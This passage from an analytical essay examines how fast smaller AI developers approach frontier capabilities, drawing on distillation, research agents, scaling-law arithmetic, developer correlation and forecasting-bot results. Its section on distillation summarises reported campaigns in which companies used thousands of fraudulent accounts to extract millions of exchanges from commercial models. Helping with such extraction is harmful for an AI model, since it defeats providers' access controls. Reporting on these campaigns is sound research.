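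Ho guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation cuts the compute needed severalfold, but not tenfold. Distillation also has limits that money can't easily remove. Student models may do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere, and a leader can keep its best model to itself. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that distillation worked better for a small model than applying reinforcement learning to it directly, but its authors expected that going beyond the teacher might take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

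If distillation narrowed a tenfold gap to a threefold one, the delay in the middle row of the first table would fall from ten months to five. That is close to the delay of about four months that Epoch AI measured for the best open models in May 2026. This agreement supports the second view only weakly, because the rate at which costs fall is very uncertain and the tenfold gap refers to companies' whole compute budgets, not to single training runs.

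### The dispute over distillation

Distillation's role in the spread of AI capabilities became a political question in 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic argued that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on such extraction. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping the practice and supports limits on chip exports to China, but it published more detail than anyone had before.

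In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models, tried to work out what those numbers mean. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax and Moonshot would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Lambert thinks this could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, but that DeepSeek's share would have a negligible effect. He may be underestimating DeepSeek's share, which would be about 1.5 to 4 billion tokens on the same assumptions, since about 4 billion were enough to train its R1 students. But those were small models learning mainly to reason, and DeepSeek's requests to Claude covered a mixture of tasks.

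The US government went further than Anthropic. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation in April, although its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that the copied abilities might not last. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. Their central claim, quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, was that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu AI) as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused.

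The advisory also challenged DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that, according to the agencies, the figure left out the cost of distilled data. The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns but did not claim that it directed them. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations an attack on China's AI development.

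The agencies listed Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and another model, but xAI released Grok 4 about six months after R1, so it can't have helped train the original R1. They also said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 for its Kimi models. But in a separate debate about distillation, Lambert (writing as natolambert in *How distillation is used today*) judged that Fable 5 probably appeared too late to have affected Kimi K3.

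Chinese officials had already responded in private at a meeting in Chengdu in July, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use by competitors.

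The investigation also found disagreement about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official said the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

People who write about the technical details mostly agree with those two people. Beren Millidge, whose company Zyphra also distils other developers' models, explains in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that training on another model's answers mainly gives a model a starting point. The largest gains come from reinforcement learning, where a model must learn from its own attempts and a rival's outputs can't replace them. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without that starting point, although its reasoning was less tidy. Millidge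 adds that American companies buy similar data from human experts, and that Chinese companies could do the same if they lost access to American models.

Lambert agrees that distillation matters less as developers do more reinforcement learning. It remains most useful when a developer enters a new field, where a few good examples can get training started. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, worse for independent laboratories than for large technology companies with their own data.

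The technical argument is more convincing than the claim that distillation is "the core" of the followers' strategy. The number of exchanges shows that companies wanted the data, but not how much it improved their models. Nobody outside the companies has compared the same model trained with and without it. A natural test may come if American companies get better at blocking extraction. The lag should then grow noticeably, especially in new fields, if distillation is the main cause of the catch-up, and stay about the same if Millidge is right.

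Compute matters under either answer. Reinforcement learning takes a great deal of it, and Lambert calls distillation a "shortcut to more compute", since a company short of chips can pay to use a rival's. The dispute matters less to small developers because they can distil from open models, whose owners often allow it. If American companies cut off access, small developers would be affected mainly later, through weaker or slower open releases.

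### Research agents

AI agents that do research could change these estimates. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human help. In the first view's terms, agents add searchers, so a team of five could try far more ideas with them than it could alone.

But agents need compute, and so do the experiments they design. A leading laboratory can run more copies of the best models than a small developer can pay for, and it can use a new model before selling it. Pilz and colleagues point out that large compute investors could have these agents work on hardware and algorithms, and so get more from their spending on compute.

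If research agents doubled what a leader gets from its compute and its rivals had no such help, a tenfold gap in compute would have the effect of a twentyfold one. That would add about three months to the delay in the middle row of the first table. If the rivals soon had equally good agents, the extra delay would disappear, because by Ho's test a gain that everyone shares leaves the gap unchanged. In April 2026 Ho expected the gains from research agents to become much larger within a few years. Leaders can run more of the best agents, so larger gains could widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

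The gains could also compound. Epoch AI describes a loop in which AI systems that do research improve the software behind AI models, and the better software produces better AI researchers. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how much software progress each increase in research effort brings. Some existing estimates are high enough for the loop to speed up, and others are too low. If it does speed up, the developer with the best agents could pull far ahead before anyone copied its methods.

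Agents may be able to replace compute only up to a point. Epoch AI notes that if the most valuable inventions show their worth only in large training runs, as the Transformer's history suggests, a laboratory full of automated researchers could still lack the chips to test their ideas. The evidence for this limit is weak, and agents may get around it, for example by learning more from small experiments.

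Many small developers, by contrast, adapt existing models, which takes modest experiments, and they are often short of people who can design the work and check the results. Agents ease that shortage even when they don't narrow the gap at the frontier. They could therefore lengthen the time a well-funded follower needs to match a leader's new model, while shortening the time between an open release and its first dangerous variant.

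## Third view: diminishing returns bring followers close

More searchers or more compute help a developer only if they improve performance. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that each further multiplication of compute improves performance less. They expect "meek" models, those trained or run on a small, fixed budget, to end up nearly as good as the world's best, even if the richest companies keep multiplying their spending every year.

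Their argument starts from training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Loss falls with training compute in a regular way, known as a scaling law:

*L* = *A* · *C*^(−*α*) + *L*₀

Here *C* is the number of calculations in training, and *L*₀ is a floor that no model's loss can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. Gundlach and colleagues use *A* = 1,070, *α* = 0.155 and *L*₀ = 1.7. With these values, each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining loss above the floor.

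### When the leader's advantage peaks

Suppose that a leader and a follower both start with $1,000, which pays for about 10²⁰ calculations. Each year chips do 1.4 times as many calculations per dollar, and better algorithms make each calculation worth 2.8 times as much. The follower never raises its budget, so its effective compute grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92-fold a year. The leader also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year, for total growth of 14-fold. After *t* years the difference in loss is

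gap = *A* · *C*₀^(−*α*) · (3.92^(−*αt*) − 14^(−*αt*))

where *C*₀ is the compute both had at the start. The leader's term falls faster, so a gap opens. Later the leader is so near the floor that it has little left to gain, while the follower is still improving. The gap peaks when the two losses are falling at the same speed:

*t*(peak) = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (*α* · ln 3.57) = 0.66 / 0.197 = 3.3 years

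| Years | Leader's spending | Follower's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

When its advantage peaks, the leader typically gives the correct next token a probability 22% higher than the follower does. By year ten the leader spends about 340,000 times as much as the follower, but the difference has fallen to 9%.

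The formula counts years from when the follower's budget was state of the art, which for $1,000 was 2017. On these numbers the leaders' advantage over a $1,000 developer peaked in 2020. But the formula predicts the shape of the curve much better than the date of the peak, which is very sensitive to *α*. An older scaling law has *α* = 0.057, for which the formula gives 9.1 years (Gundlach and colleagues say about ten), so the peak would have come around 2026. Other researchers have measured values near 0.1, which give five or six years. Faster software progress makes the peak earlier. If algorithms and data improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, the gap peaks after two years.

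### Running a model instead of training one

Many small developers never train a model from scratch and only need to run a good one. Gundlach and colleagues expect much faster convergence for these developers. They consider a user who can spend one cent per million tokens. The price of a given level of performance has been falling at least ninefold a year, so they assume that the same money runs a model effectively nine times as large each year. Developers who train efficiently increase data in proportion to model size, so a model nine times as large corresponds to 81 times the training compute. Combined with algorithmic progress, this makes the user's effective compute grow about 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the leader, until the user can afford to run the best model available.

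This calculation is generous. It counts some of the algorithmic progress twice, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge, and part of the fall in prices may come from competition between sellers. It also assumes that someone will let the user run the best model.

Gundlach and colleagues' data fit this part of the theory best. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had come very close to the best models at any price. The evidence on training is weaker. They had no data on training costs, so they compared models by number of parameters and found that the gap looked constant or was even growing. Under their theory, the gap for models with 7 billion parameters should peak around 2027, but the largest gap they observed was in 2023–2024, which doesn't fit that forecast if it reflects a real trend.

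### What a small difference in loss is worth

People buy models for what they can do, so the argument depends on how loss translates into ability. Gundlach and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve relating loss to scores on MMLU, an older version of the test. The leader and follower score about the same at first, then the leader pulls far ahead, and finally both approach the curve's maximum score.

They also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to read to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. The length in tokens is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss. They take its growth over time as a sign of convergence. In the example above, though, it grows only from 13 tokens at the peak to 30 in year ten, so an ideal observer would still recognise the better model within a sentence or two. Human readers are far from ideal observers, but the calculation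 suggests that a small gap in loss should not be treated as no gap.

Long tasks make the problem worse. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and cannot correct its mistakes, the number of steps it can complete with an overall chance of success *s* is

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. Raising that accuracy to 99.9% extends the task to 693 steps, yet the two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

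Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) checked this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns, and smaller models failed sooner. The models also got worse as they went along, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made them more likely to make new ones.

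That result favors the leaders, because larger models could complete more steps. But Sinha and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in a single turn without reasoning first, while R1, its reasoning successor, completed more than 100. GPT-5 completed over 2,100, so the leader was still far ahead, but reasoning, a method followers could copy, had made a bigger difference than any increase in size the study tested.

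### Scores with a ceiling and scores without one

A year later, three of the *Meek Models* researchers and two colleagues examined this objection in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score. On a measure without a limit, it generally closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extraordinarily slow. Otherwise the gap never closes, and it may keep growing.

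The same ability can have both kinds of measure. In chess, a cheap smartphone now beats any world champion, so small programs have caught up on win rate against humans. Playing strength against other programs can keep rising for much longer. Similarly, the difference between two error rates shrinks as both approach zero, but their ratio keeps growing. With *α* near 0.155, halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute. In the worked example, the follower's loss above the floor is twice the leader's when the gap in loss peaks, and seven times the leader's in year ten. If errors per step are proportional to that loss, the leader can then complete tasks seven times as long as the follower can, even though the gap in loss has more than halved.

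Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. They start both developers at GPT-4's level in March 2023 and use the older trend from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a doubling every seven months. The fixed-budget developer follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Run forward to 2033, their settings give the following:

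| Measure | Leader | Fixed-budget developer |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one-hour tasks | 99.97% | 97% |
| Time horizon | about 14,000 hours | about 67 hours |

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. The two models are nearly interchangeable for someone who needs an hour's work done and can check it, but they aren't comparable for someone who wants a project finished without supervision.

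### Reinforcement learning, scale and secrets

The scaling law describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, where error can't fall below a certain floor. Reinforcement learning has no such floor, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument holds for it. In competitive games, a player with exponentially growing compute may keep pulling away from the others, though returns diminish again near perfect play. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a slowdown once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. If that is right, a new training method gives the leader another period of large gains before diminishing returns set in.

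The assumption that everyone's algorithms improve equally fast is also doubtful. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that earlier research had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Their small experiments explained less than a 100-fold gain. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute raised this to 3,360-fold, mostly from the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help large training runs more than small ones. For very small runs, they estimate that algorithms improved perhaps 20-fold in a decade.

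That is about 1.35-fold a year, less than half the 2.8-fold in the worked example. If the follower progresses at only this rate while the leader keeps the 2.8-fold rate, the gap peaks after 4.6 years at twice the height, and in year ten it is still 0.30 instead of 0.09. The gap eventually closes, but too late to matter for most forecasts. This is close to a worst case, since a $1,000 developer's training runs are larger than the ones behind the 20-fold figure. According to Epoch AI, much of the measured progress may also come from better training data. Small developers can use any data that others publish.

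*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another reason for the pattern. Researchers may have found algorithms that favour large runs because they were trying to improve large runs. Hundreds of small developers looking for efficiency gains at their own scale might find some that the leaders never looked for.

Secrecy matters less at the frontier than one might expect. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and attributes 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Among smaller models, however, some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same result, and every major developer was more efficient than the typical small one. Progress shared by all developers made compute 7.5 times as effective over the period.

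Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a modest, fixed score fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when they included small ones. Their count omits the compute used for any larger model that a small one learned from, so it exaggerates what a developer could do alone. They also excluded reasoning models. Even so, their results are strong evidence that the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls quickly.

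### Long tasks in 2026

The obvious test of this view would be METR's time horizon for the best open models, but by May 2026 METR had added no open models since Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. It also warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Other results from 2026 are mixed, and most concern Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot AI announced in July.

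Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a private test of office work in which models work through thousands of files to produce spreadsheets, presentations and similar documents. K3 met 51% of the marking criteria, second only to Claude Fable 5 with 56%. It averaged nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

Kimi K3 was far behind on cyberattacks. British and American government testers used ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn a known vulnerability into a complete working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Both tests involve many steps, so the length of a task does not by itself determine how far behind a follower is.

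In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) compared Chinese and American trends on two general indexes. The Chinese models were on course to overtake the American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index, which stops at 100, but not to catch up at all on Epoch AI's, which has no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues' theory predicts this split, but the indexes also contain different tests. When scaling01 mathematically removed the effect of the ceiling, the fastest Chinese companies still showed faster peak progress than the American ones, so something other than the ceiling was helping them. In October, K3's successor overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

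Moonshot is a large developer without a fixed budget. Its results show that a large follower can come close to the leaders on some long tasks, but they provide little evidence about what a developer with $1,000 could train.

### What only this view predicts

Under the third view, the gap in scores closes even if no new developers join, no developer copies another and the gap in compute keeps widening. Continued growth in the leaders' spending also makes little difference. If the leader in the worked example stopped raising its budget after five years, the gap in year ten would be 0.06 instead of 0.09. Under the second view, such a stop would make a large difference.

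Under this view, a follower's lag in time should grow even as the gap in scores shrinks. A developer moving at 55% of the leader's speed falls another five months behind every year. One that was level with GPT-4 in March 2023 would be about 20 months behind by the end of 2026. Yet by Epoch AI's measure, small developers could download models that were only four months behind on average. Diminishing returns can't explain so short a lag. It was possible because better-funded followers built those models and gave them away.

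The view is most useful for dangers that depend on a fixed threshold. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, further improvement may add little to the harm, and falling costs will eventually bring that ability within reach of a small budget. Fogelson and colleagues contrast this with dangers that have no natural limit, such as those that grow with the number of targets an attacker can hit or the speed of an attack. For these dangers, the developer with the most compute can stay ahead indefinitely, and a defender with access to the best models may also be able to stay ahead.

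## Do more developers add new capability or repeat one another?

Extra searchers speed up progress only if they try different things, and small developers' attempts often overlap. To estimate what the overlap costs, we can split each developer's result into a shared part and an individual part:

result = *μ* + *s* · (√*ρ* · *Z* + √(1 − *ρ*) · *ε*ᵢ)

As before, *μ* is the average result and *s* is the spread. *Z* stands for how well the approach that everyone shares turns out, and *ε*ᵢ for what developer *i* adds. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two developers' results. Since *Z* moves all the results together, it can't make one attempt stand out from the rest. The expected best of *N* attempts therefore falls from *μ* + *e*(*N*) · *s* to

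*μ* + √(1 − *ρ*) · *e*(*N*) · *s*

The table gives this expected best in standard deviations above the mean.

| Attempts | Independent | Correlated at 0.5 | Correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.62 |

A correlation of 0.75 between developers' results halves the gain from having more developers. At that correlation, a thousand developers do little better than ten independent ones (a gain of 1.62 standard deviations against 1.54). If everyone adopts the best result before the next round, the correlation also halves the progress made in each round.

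Starting from different base models recovers much of the loss. Suppose the thousand developers are split evenly among ten base models whose strengths are unrelated, and results are correlated at 0.75 only between developers who share a base model. The expected best result rises to about 2.6, because some base models will be better than others and the best result will probably come from one of those.

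Nobody has measured *ρ* for small AI developers, so 0.75 is an illustration, but there is some reason to expect a high figure. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, reports that models from three companies made strongly correlated errors (0.77) when they forecast the answers to 568 questions. Errors on single questions differ from the results of whole projects, but developers who build on these models probably inherit some of their weaknesses.

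Spiro, an independent researcher, also lists 14 design ideas that were each invented three to five times by different groups. One is attention, the central mechanism of the Transformer. Such repetition has some value, since an idea probably arrives sooner if several groups are close to it, and its arrival doesn't depend on any one of them. But the number of distinct ideas grows more slowly than the number of inventors.

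A large number of developers would still be useful if very large gains were common. Spiro collected 568 experiments in which researchers removed a whole component from a model. Performance fell in 68% of them, barely changed in 19% and rose in 13%. Extreme results were more common than a normal distribution would predict, but most were failures. The experiments removed parts from finished designs, and a language model extracted most of the data, so they provide little evidence of how often a new idea produces a very large gain.

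### Large families with few founders

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and draws family trees from the site's public records of which variants were built on which base models. One tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. Thirteen of the base model's 18 direct descendants are quantised copies, which store the parameters less precisely. These copies let more people run the model but add no new capability. The other five are fine-tuned versions, and only two of those have descendants. Counting models on Hugging Face therefore overstates how much developers are searching for new capabilities.

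Laufer and colleagues then compared models by their metadata, which are labels for details such as licence, language, task and software. On average, siblings (variants of the same parent) were more alike than parent and child. If developers changed the metadata at random, a variant should resemble its parent more than its siblings, because one set of changes separates it from its parent and two sets separate it from a sibling. The result therefore suggests that developers working from the same model tended to make the same changes. Variants drifted from supporting many languages towards English only, and from restrictive licences towards permissive ones, sometimes in conflict with the parent's terms. The variants' documentation also became shorter and relied more on templates.

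This is good evidence that developers behave alike, but weaker evidence that their models do. Two variants can have identical labels but very different abilities, and software that fills in labels automatically would make sibling models look similar.

*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) used the same data to track the ability to work with images as well as text. Of 22,928 fine-tuning links that started from a text model, only 50, or about 0.2%, led to a vision-language model. Among fine-tuned vision-language models, 94.5% had a parent that could already handle images. About 60% of all vision-language models had no recorded parent.

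Thousands of people fine-tuned text models, but almost none of them added vision. A model family usually gained vision through a new model, and small developers then made many versions of it. The first vision model came about one month after the first text model in Google's Gemma family, and about 26 months after in Zhipu AI's GLM family. Vision may be unusually hard to add, since it needs new training data and an extra component to process images. The records are also incomplete. Cebrian points out that many vision-language models contain an existing language model, so progress on text still carries over to them.

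Cebrian reports that three parent models account for 48.9% of the fine-tuning links between vision-language models. That figure is probably too high, because the shares listed for the 15 leading parents add up to 100%, which suggests that the calculation left out all the other parents. Even among those 15, the links are only as concentrated as if they were split equally among about eight parents. Concentration was highest early on and fell as developers released more base models.

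### Tweaks and leaps

The Hugging Face data don't show how much each attempt improved on earlier ones. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) has that information for 19 contests that the software company MathWorks ran between 1998 and 2012. Participants submitted 47,967 entries. Each contest lasted a week and set a problem too hard to solve exactly, so there was nearly always room for a better answer. In most stages, each entry's code and score became public as soon as the organisers' system had scored it, and anyone could copy the code.

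On average, the best solution in a contest scored 40 times better than the first. Participants achieved this mainly by copying. Half of the entries were more than 90% similar to the current leader, and only 3.8% consisted mostly of new lines. About 6% of entries took the lead.

Miu and colleagues divided entries into tweaks, which made small changes to the leading solution, and leaps, which differed greatly from it. Leaps made up between a quarter and a third of all entries, but only one in 17 of those that took the lead. On average, a successful leap improved the score 11 times as much as a successful tweak, so leaps supplied about 40% of the total improvement. A leap was five to eight times less likely to succeed than a tweak, so its expected gain per entry was perhaps one and a half to two times as large. But leaps take longer to write, and successful ones varied so much in size that a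 few probably account for most of the gain from leaps.

This supports the first view in two ways. First, tweaks by many people accumulated. A typical participant copied from only two or three recent entries, yet entries that took the lead contained code from 19 people on average. Second, if a fixed share of participants gamble on something new, a larger crowd produces more leaps. In a follow-up on the same contests, *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (2020), Miu, Gulley and colleagues credit most of the progress to people who switched between copying and innovating as the situation required.

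But the variety of code shrank as each contest went on, since nearly everyone was refining the same solution. Miu and colleagues warn that a crowd can stay with an inferior approach just because it has already put so much work into it. AI developers also face higher costs than the contestants did. Testing a new prompt is nearly free, but testing a new way to train a large model can cost millions of dollars, so small developers will try fewer new training methods.

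### When copying is too fast

Kerber and Saam's simulations suggested that faster copying means faster progress. But in their model, a firm's activities don't affect one another, so copying a better firm can't lead a firm into a dead end. Real problems often have many solutions that look good until someone tries something quite different. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether fast communication helps a group solve such problems.

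In 2007 Lazer and Friedman simulated groups of problem-solvers. Groups whose members could see everyone's solutions did worse in the long run than groups whose members saw only a few neighbours' solutions. But in 2012 Mason and Watts ran an experiment with people in eight different networks and found that the networks that spread information fastest did best.

A later experiment with more skilled participants supported Lazer and Friedman's finding. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, recruited 180 data scientists for 16 competitions, with one group in each. The competitions were paired, and both groups in a pair had the same starting solutions and the same problem, such as choosing which of 14 variables to use to predict a company's weekly sales. In one group, each participant saw the top four solutions in the group. In the other, each saw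 only the solutions of four fixed neighbours. In each of 15 rounds, participants could add a variable, drop one, or adopt a solution they had seen.

After the first round, the average solution was 69% better in the groups that shared everything, but by the end these groups were behind the slower-sharing group in all eight pairs. The best solution was on average 20% better in the slower-sharing groups. Four of them found the best possible solution, and none of the groups that shared everything did. Both kinds of group experimented equally often, but people in the groups that shared everything were soon all experimenting on the same mediocre solution.

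The conflict with Mason and Watts may come from how people learn from each other. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) showed that either type of network can perform better, depending on how members choose what to copy. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) offers another explanation. In its simulation, 16 agents search a landscape for its highest peak, and each can see only nearby points. An agent that copies jumps to the position of a more successful neighbour, while one that collaborates stays where it is and learns which additional steps its neighbours, who have different skills, can see from its position.

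On problems with many local optima, agents that only copied one another had a better average solution than agents that worked alone, but their best solution was worse. Agents that collaborated found better solutions than either group. Networks that spread information slowly did best when agents mostly copied, and fully connected networks did best when agents mostly collaborated.

For AI, a group's best result determines how early a new capability appears, and its average result determines how many developers have it. If small developers mainly copy the current leading open model, they may all become competent quickly but discover less than they would have separately. The groups studied had at most 20 members, and Brackbill and Centola's participants could make only one small change at a time, so the size of the effect among hundreds of AI developers is unknown. Still, the effect weakens the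 earlier conclusion that shorter rounds always speed things up. Developers who combine one another's methods, rather than just switching to whichever model is ahead, should lose less variety.

### What small developers have added

The best measurements of what small developers contribute come from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments in which AI bots predict real events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Metaculus also enters its own plain bots, which search the news, give a model a standard prompt of about 30 lines and combine five forecasts. Comparing other people's bots with these gives an idea of how much a better scaffold improves forecasts.

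In *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, Ben Wilson of Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding helped bots about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with scaffolds beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points per question. New models were improving plain bots by about 0.9 points a month, so the advantage equaled 6 to 12 months of model progress.

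The estimate describes only the best scaffolds, because Wilson compared just the top five of 134 bots with the baseline. Some of their lead may have been luck. The advantage was also new. In the second quarter of 2025, a plain bot had come second out of 96, so nearly all the scaffolds built by then helped less than having the best model. Metaculus' *FutureEval* cautions that even in the later tournaments, a scaffold gave this advantage "only on top of the right model". A small developer could get months ahead of other users of a frontier model, but still needed access to one.

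Such scaffolds don't take large teams to build. Some of the top ten bots in autumn 2025 took less than 40 hours to build, and development time had almost no correlation with score. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots in early 2026, and the best plain bot came 18th out of 173. Scaffolds probably don't explain all of the gap between that bot and the leaders, because it used GPT-5.1, whereas most of the leading bot makers who answered a survey had moved to GPT-5.4.

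Metaculus also tested whether adding more bots to a team improves its forecasts. It combined the forecasts of the top-ranked bots and compared them with those of ten professional forecasters. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and −12 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 11% lower than the professionals did. In spring 2026, the best single bot scored −4.5 and teams of two to ten scored about −2, but larger teams did worse. The summer tournament had the same pattern. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the top ten bots together and −12.08 for all 274.

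Correlated errors would explain why the benefit ran out so soon, because averaging cancels only the errors that forecasters don't share. If errors are correlated at 0.77, as in Spiro's data, even an unlimited number of equally good forecasters would reduce the typical error by only 12%. Once the benefit runs out, adding weaker bots makes the team's forecasts worse. Weaker attempts don't do the same harm when developers are looking for a better method, since they can ignore the failures and keep the best result.

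Small developers have also improved training itself. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants can build on the previous record-holder's code. The starting point in May 2024 took 45 minutes, and by early 2025 the record was under three minutes, a 15-fold improvement in about eight months. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues had estimated that algorithms for very small training runs improved only about 20-fold in a decade. The comparison is loose because part of the contest's gain came from using the chips more efficiently, but it suggests that there was a lot of room for improvement at this scale once people started looking.

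Some improvements from the contest also worked on large models. One record came from Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Moonshot AI later used a version of it to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Other improvements suited only the contest's hardware and small model.

Leading laboratories can also absorb outsiders' scaffolds. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025) describes how developers train into a model what people first achieved with software around it. For example, users once had to prompt models to reason step by step, and OpenAI then trained o1 to do so by itself. Schiestle and Imbrie argue that this process lets many more people contribute to the frontier. Their best-known examples support this only weakly, since step-by-step prompting came from researchers at Google. But the process means that a small developer's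 advantage from a good scaffold may last only until the next model, while the leading laboratory keeps the idea.

### Where numbers help

Parallel work speeds up progress most when people can test a change with few resources and others can build on the result immediately. Scaffolds and small-scale training methods meet both conditions, as did the programming contests. In these areas, a forecaster should expect small developers to get noticeably more out of a newly released model within months, and so should not treat its score on release day as its limit.

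Having more developers helps much less when progress requires a large training run or a new kind of data, as adding vision to language models usually did. The number of organisations that can build a base model then matters more than the number that can modify one. In the formula for the expected best result, going from five independent developers of base models to six adds 0.10 standard deviations, about the same as going from 1,000 small developers to 2,000 when their results are correlated at 0.75. The formula treats a large laboratory's attempt as no more ambitious than a fine-tuning project, so it probably undervalues the sixth base-model developer. One more company that trains and publishes its own models should therefore change a forecast of new capabilities more than another thousand people fine-tuning existing ones.

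## How far behind the followers are, and how this is measured

Small developers mostly build on models that better-funded followers release, so a forecast for them has to start from how far those models lag behind the frontier. Published estimates of this lag vary widely, even for a single model. DeepSeek released the open-weight model V4 Pro in April 2026. yaroslavvb used the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis and found V4 Pro level with a closed model 2.2 months older. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put it about eight months behind the frontier. These figures may both be right, because they come from different tests and analysts use different rules for deciding when a follower has caught up.

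### One scale for every model

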